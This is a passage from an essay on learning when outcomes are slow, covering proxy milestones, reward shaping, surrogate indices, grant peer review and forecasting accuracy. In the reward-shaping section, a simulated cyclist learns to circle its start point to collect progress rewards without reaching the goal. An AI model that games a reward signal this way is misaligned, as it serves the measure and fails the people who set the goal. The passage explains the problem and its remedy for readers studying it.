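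The averages for debriefs (0.67 and 0.79) are larger than the average for ordinary feedback (0.41), but they aren't directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and measures. Most of the rigorous research on debriefs took place in training, with events such as a simulated resuscitation of a newborn or a soldiers' navigation exercise. Participants could see within hours how the event had turned out.

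The founder can't usefully debrief her choice of market in the first year, because nobody knows yet whether it was right, but she can debrief a sales meeting the same afternoon. If she wrote down beforehand that the finance director would object to the price, and a colleague noted that he objected to the length of the contract instead, they have something specific to discuss. The colleague's notes also keep her from misremembering the meeting as having gone the way she expected.

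### The dispute over imitation

In their interview, Sutton and Patel disagreed about how much people learn by copying one another. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal, kill it and process the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no one could work out the whole procedure by reasoning. As Patel explained Henrich's theory, groups discovered it over many generations, and each new hunter starts by imitating his elders and may then make small changes.

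Sutton accepted this account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He gave the examples of infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use, and squirrels, which learn about the world without going to school. He argued that psychologists have found basic processes in animals for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. Patel objected that no other animal can build semiconductors or go to the moon, and that these abilities are the ones that need explaining. Sutton answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

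The young zebra finch suggests how both could be right. It memorises a tutor's song as the target for its practice, but no tutor shows it how to move its vocal muscles, so it has to find the movements by trial and error. Sutton allowed for something similar in children, who may want to make the sounds they hear but have no examples of the movements that produce them. A doctoral student likewise has to find her own way to write a clear argument, but her idea of a clear argument comes largely from other people.

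Imitation may be a simple mental process, but it can save a learner a lot of experience. A hunter who copies a working procedure avoids thousands of failed hunts and some food that could kill him. Imitation saves the most where failure does serious harm or results are slow. Sutton pointed out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by learning entirely from experience, without human knowledge. But AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed and see who won each one, while a founder can start only a few companies.

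Tradition is also more reliable when it is tested often. Seal hunters find out every season whether their methods feed their families, and a group that forgets an important step will soon go hungry. Advice about which companies to start takes longer to test and the results are noisier, so experienced people can keep passing on bad advice for a long time.

Passing knowledge between people is also inefficient, since every child has to learn again what its parents already knew. Sutton expects digital learners to avoid this, because one system could learn about the world once and others could start from a copy. He thinks this would save a huge amount of repeated learning and be much more important than learning from people.

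### Experience that somebody else paid for

The founder needed only fourteen of the investor's verdicts, but somebody had to watch hundreds of companies first. Her effective horizon is short because she can use results that other people waited years to see. Whether an AI could do the same depends partly on whether it can also inherit that judgement.

Few mentors have seen hundreds of outcomes. If twenty of the adviser's forty students took bold questions and twenty took safe ones, he could detect a very large difference between the groups' success rates, such as 50% against 10%, but not 30% against 20%. He probably learned most of his finer distinctions from his own teachers and colleagues, or from the same early signals that his student sees, though he may sound equally sure of all his advice.

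Judgement can get worse as people pass it on. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two research questions 70% of the time, and his student learns to agree with him 90% of the time. If her disagreements with him are random, she will be right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Her student will be right 63% of the time, and the next one 60%. To stop the decline, someone has to compare the inherited view with results.

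Asking several colleagues can help. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If all three trained under the same professor and make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time, although their agreement will make the answer look more reliable.

Ma and colleagues found that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. The most talented students may also be the most independent, so this doesn't prove that working on different topics causes success. But a causal effect would be plausible if general skills, such as recognising a question that an experiment can settle, stay useful for longer than opinions about which topics are promising.

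Even a mentor who remembers many cases perfectly is working from old evidence. Suppose an investor is advising a founder who sells software to hospitals, and such companies take eight years to succeed or fail. The latest final results the investor has seen come from choices made eight years ago. Hospitals may have changed how they buy software since then, and the founder's own result won't be known for another eight years. The investor can get more recent evidence only from companies that haven't yet succeeded or failed, by watching whether they win customers, raise money or keep their staff. To use that evidence, the investor has to know how well those early events predict the final result.

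## Milestones that stand in for distant outcomes

People who wait years for results usually guide their work by *proxy milestones*, early events that stand in for the outcome. A scientist gets an experiment to work, publishes a paper and sees other researchers cite it. A founder builds a prototype, wins customers and raises funding. A manager has quarterly sales targets. These milestones come long before anyone knows whether the research mattered or the company will last.

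Some milestones help cause the outcome. A working prototype does, because the founder can't sell software that doesn't exist. Others, such as an admiring article in a trade magazine, are mostly signs that things are going well. Many are both, like a funding round, which pays two years of salaries and shows that investors who have studied many companies think well of this one.

The founder can tell whether a milestone is a cause of success or only a sign of it by asking whether her chances would improve if someone simply gave it to her. A gift of $2 million would improve them, but a thousand names bought from a broker for her mailing list would hardly change them, even if successful companies tend to have long mailing lists. A sign can be a good guide as long as nobody aims at it. Once she starts buying names, the length of the list no longer shows how many people want the software.

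Even a milestone that helps cause the final outcome can lose its value in this way. A manager who meets the March sales target by persuading customers to place their April orders early has sold nothing extra.

### Near goals and faster learning

Milestones can help a learner by breaking up a long task, even when they predict nothing. Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, tested this with 40 children aged seven to ten who were far behind in subtraction. Thirty of them worked alone on 42 pages of problems, in half-hour sessions on consecutive school days. The researchers suggested that some aim for six pages a session and that others aim to finish all 42 pages by the end of the seventh session. Both goals required the same pace. They suggested to a third group only that they do as many pages as they could.

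After four sessions, all the children took a subtraction test. Just before the test, they saw each type of problem for two seconds and rated how sure they were that they could solve it.

| Suggested goal | Material completed | Self-judgements that proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Six pages a session | 74% | 80% |
| All 42 pages by the seventh session | 55% | 54% |
| None | 53% | 51% |

The children with near goals also did best on the test, while those with a distant goal did no better than those with no goal. Each group had about ten children, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The improvement in self-judgement is still striking, because the children with distant goals had also practised subtraction, yet they rated themselves no higher than children who had received no instruction did.

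Adults can often turn a distant goal into daily ones, but these children couldn't because they had not yet learned division. Their advantage over the founder was that every six pages they finished completed a seventh of the task, whereas the founder may hold six sales meetings without making any progress.

The brain may treat subgoals as goals in their own right. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a learner splits a task into subtasks and gives itself a "pseudo-reward" for completing each one, so it can improve at a subtask before it has ever completed the whole task. In 2011, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked for this in people playing a game where they drove a truck to a package and then delivered it to a house. Players earned nothing just for reaching the package. Sometimes the package jumped farther from the truck without changing the length of the whole journey, so only the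 subgoal became more distant. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites this study, along with one by Diuk and colleagues, as support for prediction errors at both the goal and subgoal levels.

Deliveries in the game took seconds, so the game is very different from running a company. If the same process works over months, the founder could learn how to get meetings with hospitals well before any of them buys, but she could also become very good at getting meetings that don't lead to sales.

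### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Computer scientists have had this problem when training machines. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal by rewarding it for moving towards it. They did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple numerical version. The cyclist loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If each step forward also adds 3 points, a step forward and a step back produce a net gain of 1 point (−1 + 3 − 1 = 1). A cyclist who repeats this forever scores higher than one who reaches the goal.

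The slides explain a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Extra rewards for progress, known as *reward shaping*, never change which policy is best if they have this form:

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

- s is the situation before a step, and s′ is the situation after it.
- Φ (phi) is the potential, a number that the designer assigns to each situation to show how promising it is.
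- γ is the discount factor.

Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, this is the only form that is safe in every task. With any other kind of bonus, the designer needs to know more about the task to be sure that a worse policy won't look best. In the cycling example, γ is 1 and the four positions on the way to the goal might have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did without bonuses.

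We can apply the same rule to the founder. As before, a successful sale is worth 1 and γ is 1. Her earlier estimates can serve as the potentials, 0.05 for a prototype and 0.15 for paying customers. The potential is 0 once the company has been sold or closed.

| What happens after the prototype | Bonus for winning customers | Adjustment at the end | Real reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customers, company closes | none | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
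| Customers, company closes | +0.10 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Customers, successful sale | +0.10 | −0.15 | 1 | 0.95 |

Every total is 0.05 below the real reward, so the ranking of the three histories stays the same. She gets the bonus for winning customers early, when she can learn from it, and the same amount is subtracted when the company ends. The cyclist's mistake recurs when a manager earns a bonus in March for sales moved forward from April, because the manager usually keeps the money.

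If the potential is the learner's own estimate of value, the real reward plus F is exactly the temporal-difference error. Sutton's founder, who feels rewarded as her chances rise, is therefore shaping her own rewards safely, as long as she also feels the loss when her chances fall.

Klassen adds that learning becomes easy when the potential equals the true value of each situation under the best policy. The best action then scores zero on average and any worse action immediately scores below zero, so the learner only has to look one step ahead, however distant the outcome. But anyone who knew those values would already have solved the problem.

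A rough potential can still help. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, a simulated learner had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential used a crude estimate of the steps remaining, which assumed that the five legs were equally long. For a journey of about 50 steps, each flag cut the estimate by 10. With this potential, the learner found a good route sooner.

The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. A bad potential can still slow learning, and the founder has few real outcomes to correct it with.

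### Predicting long-run effects from early measures

The founder used a milestone to predict an outcome when she compared her two sales approaches, starting with nurses or with the purchasing office, by how often they won customers. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make such predictions from many early measures at once, and what has to be true for them to be right.

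The method combines two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has run long enough to reveal the early measures but not the outcome. The other consists of older records, from people outside the experiment, that include both. An analyst uses the older records to predict the outcome from the early measures:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of early measures, and X is what was known about each person beforehand. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average index for people who received the treatment minus the average for people who did not.

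The crucial assumption is *surrogacy*. Among people with the same early measures and background, the outcome must not depend on whether they received the treatment. The treatment's whole effect must therefore pass through the early measures. The method also requires that the treatment was assigned at random, or as good as at random, and that the early measures predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data.

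Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial with 5,445 participants had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set those long-run results aside and tried to predict them from Riverside's early data. They used records from three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment.

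| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's nine-year prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true figure. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate almost twice as high as the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded. The index was also more precise than the direct nine-year estimate, with a standard error 35% smaller, because it left out much of the luck in people's later working lives.

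But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data to compare. With one quarter of data, the same method missed most of the effect. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Nearly all the method's power comes from that assumption, which nobody can check until some long-run results are in.

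*The Proximal Surrogate Index (2026)* applied the standard method to another job-training programme, Job Corps, which is for disadvantaged young Americans. The method substantially underestimated the programme's effect on earnings and employment in the fourth year. Participants had spent the early period in training instead of working, so they looked like people with poor prospects. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, which made early employment a much better guide to later outcomes. For the same reason that Job Corps did, a founder who spends two years building reliable software might look worse at first than a rival who immediately sells a flimsy version.

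The method can also overestimate long-run effects. Suppose hospitals with energetic managers tend both to try new software and to keep using it. The founder's records would show that trials are often followed by renewals, but a free gift that persuaded other hospitals to try the software might not increase renewals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices (2024)* explains that hidden causes like this can produce an overestimate even when the whole effect passes through the early measure. In the worst case, a change raises the early measure but lowers the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

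Online companies have the most experience of how often early and late effects disagree, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

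The exceptions often involved quality. Facebook switched off some clickbait protections for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Two months is also a short wait for a founder, so the agreement at Netflix is only weak evidence about milestones that come years before the outcome.

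### How much waiting a weak proxy saves

Suppose an outcome takes five years, or 260 weeks, and a milestone that is available after one week has a correlation of 0.3 with it. Correlation, written r, is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when either predicts the other perfectly. At 0.3, the milestone accounts for only 9% of the variation in the outcome. The number of trials needed to detect a change still depends, as before, on how large the change is compared with the ordinary spread of results:

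trials needed ∝ (spread / size of change)²

The milestone might be a noisy estimate of the outcome, such as an expert's guess at what a project will be worth. If both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a new strategy that raises the outcome by d raises the estimate by only r × d, where r is the correlation between them. Detecting this smaller effect takes 1/r² times as many trials, or about 11 when r is 0.3. Eleven one-week trials therefore give about as much information about the strategy as one five-year trial, and a learner who runs them one after another waits 11 weeks instead of 260.

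Using the milestone reduces the number of trials far more if the strategy affects the outcome only through the milestone. A strategy that raises the milestone by d then raises the outcome by just r × d, and by stopping at the milestone the learner avoids the noise from everything else that affects the outcome. Measuring the five-year outcome now takes 11 times as many trials as measuring the one-week milestone. The founder's two sales approaches fit this pattern. Winning customers had a correlation of about 0.26 with a successful sale, and 1/0.26² is about 15, close to the ratio between the 1,470 companies and the 94 that the two comparisons required.

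These figures are for separate trials. Weekly readings from one company provide less evidence, because the same luck affects them all. If the milestone is a noisy measure of the outcome, 11 readings from one company provide only about half as much evidence about a strategy as that company's final result, and no number of readings can provide more than the final result.

More data also can't reveal an effect that bypasses the milestone. Suppose the founder considers promising each hospital its own custom features. The promises raise her chance of winning customers from 40% to 60%, but the work of keeping those promises cuts a company with customers' chance of eventually being sold successfully from 15% to 8%. Companies without customers still succeed 1% of the time.

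- Judging by customers, she predicts that the promises will raise her chance of a successful sale from 6.6% to 9.4%.
- In fact they lower it to 5.2%.

With a sample of ninety-four companies per strategy, she would probably decide to make the promises. With nine thousand, she would be certain but still wrong, because she is counting customers and the harm comes later. She would have to measure something else, such as the hours her engineers spend on each hospital, or wait for some of the companies to be sold or close.

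### When the measure replaces the goal

The founder in that example knows that customers are a means to an end, but people can lose sight of this. A company that wants satisfied customers may track survey scores, and its managers may start to treat the scores as the satisfaction itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this *surrogation*. It differs from cheating because a manager who cheats knows that raising the scores isn't the same as satisfying customers.

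In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy, and weaker when it depended on several. In a later paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation, perhaps because they remembered what the measure was for.

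Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing metrics from replacing your strategy*, the bank has since replaced its single measure with several customer-focused ones.

Athey and colleagues recommend multiple measures on statistical grounds. An advertiser who records how long people stay on the website, as well as clicks, is more likely to notice that a misleading advertisement attracts clicks but no buyers. But extra measures help only if they catch what the others miss. Facebook's clickbait users looked more active by most measures after a month, so adding another measure of activity would have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

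### Setbacks before success

Missing a milestone can be as misleading as meeting one. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied scientists near the start of their careers who applied for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. The grant averaged $1.3 million over five years. The study compared 561 applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with 623 who scored just below it. The two groups had been alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier publications and citations.

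Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by researchers who narrowly missed an NIH grant were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for those who narrowly won one. Both groups published about as many papers, although the near misses had less NIH money at first. The near misses' papers were also more likely to report clinical trials or be cited by them, so their advantage went beyond citation counts.

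These figures cover only people who stayed in the NIH system. After a near miss, a scientist had a 12.6% chance of disappearing from it permanently within ten years. If the weaker scientists left, those who remained would look better even if they had learned nothing from the setback. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the narrow winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. This gave the winners an unrealistically large advantage, but the near misses still did better.

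The setback therefore seems to have improved the work of those who carried on, but nobody knows how. The researchers found no measurable sign that the near misses succeeded because of better collaborators, a move to another university or a change of direction. They may have worked harder, or learned something from the refusal that the winners had no reason to look for.

The study compared applicants whose scores were almost the same, so it doesn't show that reviewers' scores are worthless. Applicants well above the threshold had better records beforehand than the near misses, though the two groups did about equally well afterwards. The study's measure of success is also partly a proxy, because it uses citations, which only roughly track the value of research and which AI developers have begun to use as training data. But near the threshold, the grant decision predicted who would do good work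 little better than chance. A young scientist who learned from a narrow rejection as though it were an actual outcome would have lowered her opinion of her research for no good reason, and some of those who left science may have done this.

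## How good long-horizon judgement becomes in research, strategy and management

Learning from quick signals is worthwhile only if it gives people good judgement about results that are years away. A long career or a few successes can't prove that someone has this judgement. If 1,000 founders each had a 20% chance of success with every company, whatever they did, about eight of them would succeed with all of their first three. To find skill, researchers have to check whether people with a good record or expert knowledge do better than others on the next attempt, and then rule out other explanations, such as reputation.

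### Regular environments and clear feedback

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had studied professionals who felt sure of themselves and were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

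Nurses in newborn wards can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and they soon found out whether they were right. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, other traders would already have acted on it. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because good bets pay off over many hands.

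The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment *kind* if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and *wicked* if feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Learning Spy, 2015) gives weather forecasting as Hogarth's example of a kind environment. His best-known example of a wicked one is an early twentieth-century hospital ward, where a doctor had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

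An investor's rejections can come true in the same way, if a company fails for lack of his money.

A founder clearly fails the second condition when judged by the fate of her companies, but she may meet both conditions for a sales meeting. The two conditions apply specifically to intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, so someone who reasons from a good causal model may need less practice.

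### Scientists judging proposals

The NIH asks panels of scientists to score research proposals, and generally funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reported on two economists' analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. The scores are percentile ranks, and lower is better. A score ten points worse, about one standard deviation, was associated with 19% fewer highly cited papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

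The economists compared applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and universities, so the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs. The reviewers were best at identifying exceptional work. Grants with nearly perfect scores led to noticeably more of the most highly cited papers than grants ranked around the tenth percentile. The scores did not help screen out projects whose papers hardly anyone would cite.

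But the effect is small compared with how much grants vary. The average grant's papers received 291 citations, so 15% is about 44 citations, while the standard deviation was 574. Differences between fields and years account for some of that spread. Even so, a typical difference in score is of little use for predicting which of two projects will do better, although the effect is clear across 130,000 grants.

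Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 of the same grants, all with scores in the best 20%. When they compared a more productive grant with a less productive one, the more productive grant had the better score only about 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a more recent review of the dispute, concludes that the scores are informative within the best 2% but almost uninformative from there to the 20% mark. Funding agencies usually set the cutoff between 10% and 20%, so the scores are almost uninformative where they matter most. That fits the careers of the young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant and went on to do slightly better work than those who narrowly won one.

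Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, object that such tests are unfair to the reviewers. Only funded projects have results to count, which is like judging an entrance exam by only the students who passed it. The few proposals funded despite poor scores are not a random selection, and NIH staff often get applicants to fix the problems that reviewers found. Reviewers may therefore be better at separating good proposals from bad ones across all applicants than the results of funded projects suggest.

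The economists found little sign that reputation explained the reviewers' success. Famous scientists may get better scores and more citations because they are famous, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. But once the economists had accounted for past publications, adding career stage, earlier grants and university rank barely changed the result. Shared taste is harder to rule out, since the people who score a proposal and the people who later cite its papers belong to the same field. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. So reviewers may partly be predicting what their colleagues will like.

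That is also what they get the most feedback on. Every month a scientist sees which papers her colleagues discuss and cite, and every week she sees whether her own experiments work. But she has to wait years to find out whether she scored a proposal correctly, and if the panel rejected it, she may never know.

### Forecasting politics over months

The best-known evidence on strategic judgement comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In a project that ran for almost 20 years, he asked experts to rate the likelihood of political and economic outcomes, such as a government losing power at the next election. Kahneman and Klein took the results to mean that experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasting, and that the task was impossible.

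Tetlock gives a milder account of his original study in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and often did no better than someone who assumed that events would keep happening as often as before, but they did do better than chance. Most of the questions covered one to five years, so the study couldn't show that longer forecasts were hopeless.

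The experts in that project had little chance to learn from their forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments that gave participants much better feedback. Each year, participants could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities, changed them whenever they liked, and could see their scores and rankings.

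Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training course for forecasters that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to revise their estimates in proportion to new evidence, and to watch for common biases. Forecasters randomly assigned to the course were 6 to 11% more accurate than those who did not take it, so talent can't explain the difference.

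Some forecasters were also much better than others. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how researchers put each year's top performers together in elite teams. These "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average if they had mostly been lucky. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next.

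Talent and the company of other good forecasters could account for much of this. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters were better at reasoning and spotting patterns, and more open-minded. They also updated their forecasts more often and treated forecasting as a skill to practise. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created."

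The tournaments are good evidence that people can improve at strategic forecasting when they get regular scores. But the questions covered events only a few weeks to several months ahead (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021).

### From months to decades

There is much less evidence about longer forecasts. According to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, few public records exist of scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that older long-range forecasts were often too vague to score.

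Tetlock had fortunately asked a few questions in 1988 and 1997 that he could score in 2022. Forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 the chance that particular borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues graded each answer with a Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

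| Subject | Average score of specialists | Average score of non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than non-specialists. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true average frequency for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of openly going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over non-specialists. As the horizon grew, forecasts about borders got worse about two and a half times as fast as forecasts about proliferation.

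The proliferation specialists can't have learned this from scored 25-year forecasts, because nuclear weapons were only 43 years old in 1988. They probably reasoned from causes, such as which governments wanted a bomb and which could enrich uranium. If so, they had learned about distant outcomes mostly from things they could observe much sooner.

However, only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three of the listed countries became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea). A specialist who happened to be worried about Pakistan would look skilful at several horizons. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they call the period placid.

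Part of long-range judgement is arithmetic, which anyone can learn without waiting for an outcome. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years raised it too little for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

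Newer evidence is less encouraging. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups far outperformed educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

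The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, but they are a poor guide when something changes quickly. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and subject experts had given it 8.6%.

The participants' accuracy on these short-range questions had no relation to how large they thought the risks to humanity were by 2100. Good short-range forecasters therefore disagree about the distant future as much as everyone else, so we can't yet use their records to decide which of them to believe. This doesn't prove that skill at forecasting a few years ahead is useless over longer periods.

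Some things can be roughly predicted decades ahead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested simple statistical models on ten economic variables. For forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, the best models' ranges contained the real figure about as often as they should. To prove skill at such horizons, a strategist has to beat models like these, and there is little evidence that people do.

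### Founders, investors and managers

A founder who succeeds once is more likely to succeed again. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner et al., 2010) measures this among founders backed by venture capital, which is money from funds that invest in young companies. It counts a company as a success if it went public, meaning that it sold shares on a stock market.

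| Founder's history | Chance that the next company succeeds |
|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30% |
| First company | 18% |
| Failed before | 20% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a founder learns from one company. Suppose founders learn nothing, and half of them always have a 33% chance of success while the other half always have a 3% chance. First companies then succeed 18% of the time. Most founders who succeed once belong to the better half, so they succeed again about 30% of the time, as in the real data. But founders who failed the first time should succeed only about 15% of the time, because more of them belong to the weaker half. (Any other mix of fixed abilities that fits the first two figures also gives 15%.)

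The real figure is 20%. The extra five percentage points could come from what founders learn from a failure, or from investors giving a second chance mainly to founders who seem to have been unlucky. Either way, most of the gap between successful founders and the rest can be explained without anyone having learned anything from the first company's result.

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010), the full study behind these figures, found that successful founders were repeatedly good at choosing the right industry and the right time to start. This suggests that people can learn without quick, clear feedback, because a choice of market takes years to prove right or wrong. But the researchers also point out that past success can help a founder succeed again, because customers and suppliers who believe she has a gift for timing are more willing to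 commit to her next company.

An earlier version of the paper, *Skill vs Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, reports that money from experienced venture capital firms raised the chance of success only for founders who had not succeeded before. Experienced investors may give good advice that proven founders no longer need, or they may be better at spotting talented beginners, whereas any investor can spot someone who has already taken a company public.

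Reputation seems to matter even more for the investors themselves. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) found in *The persistent effect of initial success* that each additional company that went public among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted a success rate up to 8% higher on later investments, though the advantage faded with time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, but the firms that had them did not go on to choose places and times better than others. Their lasting advantage was access to later funding rounds and larger groups of investors, probably because good companies wanted their money.

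Marginal Revolution's *Do founders outperform at venture capital?* (2022) quotes a study of founders who became investors. Compared with professional investors, successful founders picked successes 6.5 percentage points more often, and founders whose company had failed did so 4 points less often. If running a company taught people how to invest, the failed founders should have had an advantage too. The successful founders also had better companies to choose from, which could explain part of their lead.

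Investors do get quicker signals, such as whether a company wins customers. These could teach them a lot about how to help a company but little about whether they were right to choose it, because they don't get monthly reports from the companies they turned down to compare it with.

For managers in general, previous experience seems to add little. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of people starting new jobs of many kinds. The amount of experience they brought had a correlation of only about 0.06 with their performance. Employers had already chosen these people partly for their experience, so those with little of it may have had other strengths. The result also doesn't cover what people learn during years in the same job.

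Hiring is one of a manager's most important tasks, and people often do it badly but confidently. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. The training school regularly sent back statistics showing that his unit's assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. The feedback was accurate and timely, but it came as statistics about many candidates, while each interview gave him a vivid impression of one.

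### Skill in some parts of a job and not others

Kahneman and Klein argue that most professionals are experts at some of their tasks but not others, which they call "fractionated expertise." Auditors can be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell which companies' sales will grow next year but not which shares are underpriced.

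By the same reasoning, scientists should become very good at experimental technique. A badly prepared sample usually ruins an experiment within days, and the scientist can change one step and try again. She gets much less practice at choosing questions. Even feedback on technique can mislead her. If a contaminated chemical gives the same clear but false result every time, repeating the experiment only makes her more confident in it.

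Negotiation is also partly kind and partly wicked. The founder sees the finance director's reaction at once and soon learns whether the hospital will sign. After a hundred negotiations she will probably be good at keeping talks going and finding terms people can accept. But when a hospital signs for $80,000 a year, she doesn't learn that it would have paid $110,000. She could charge too little for years and take her high rate of signed contracts as a sign that her prices are right.

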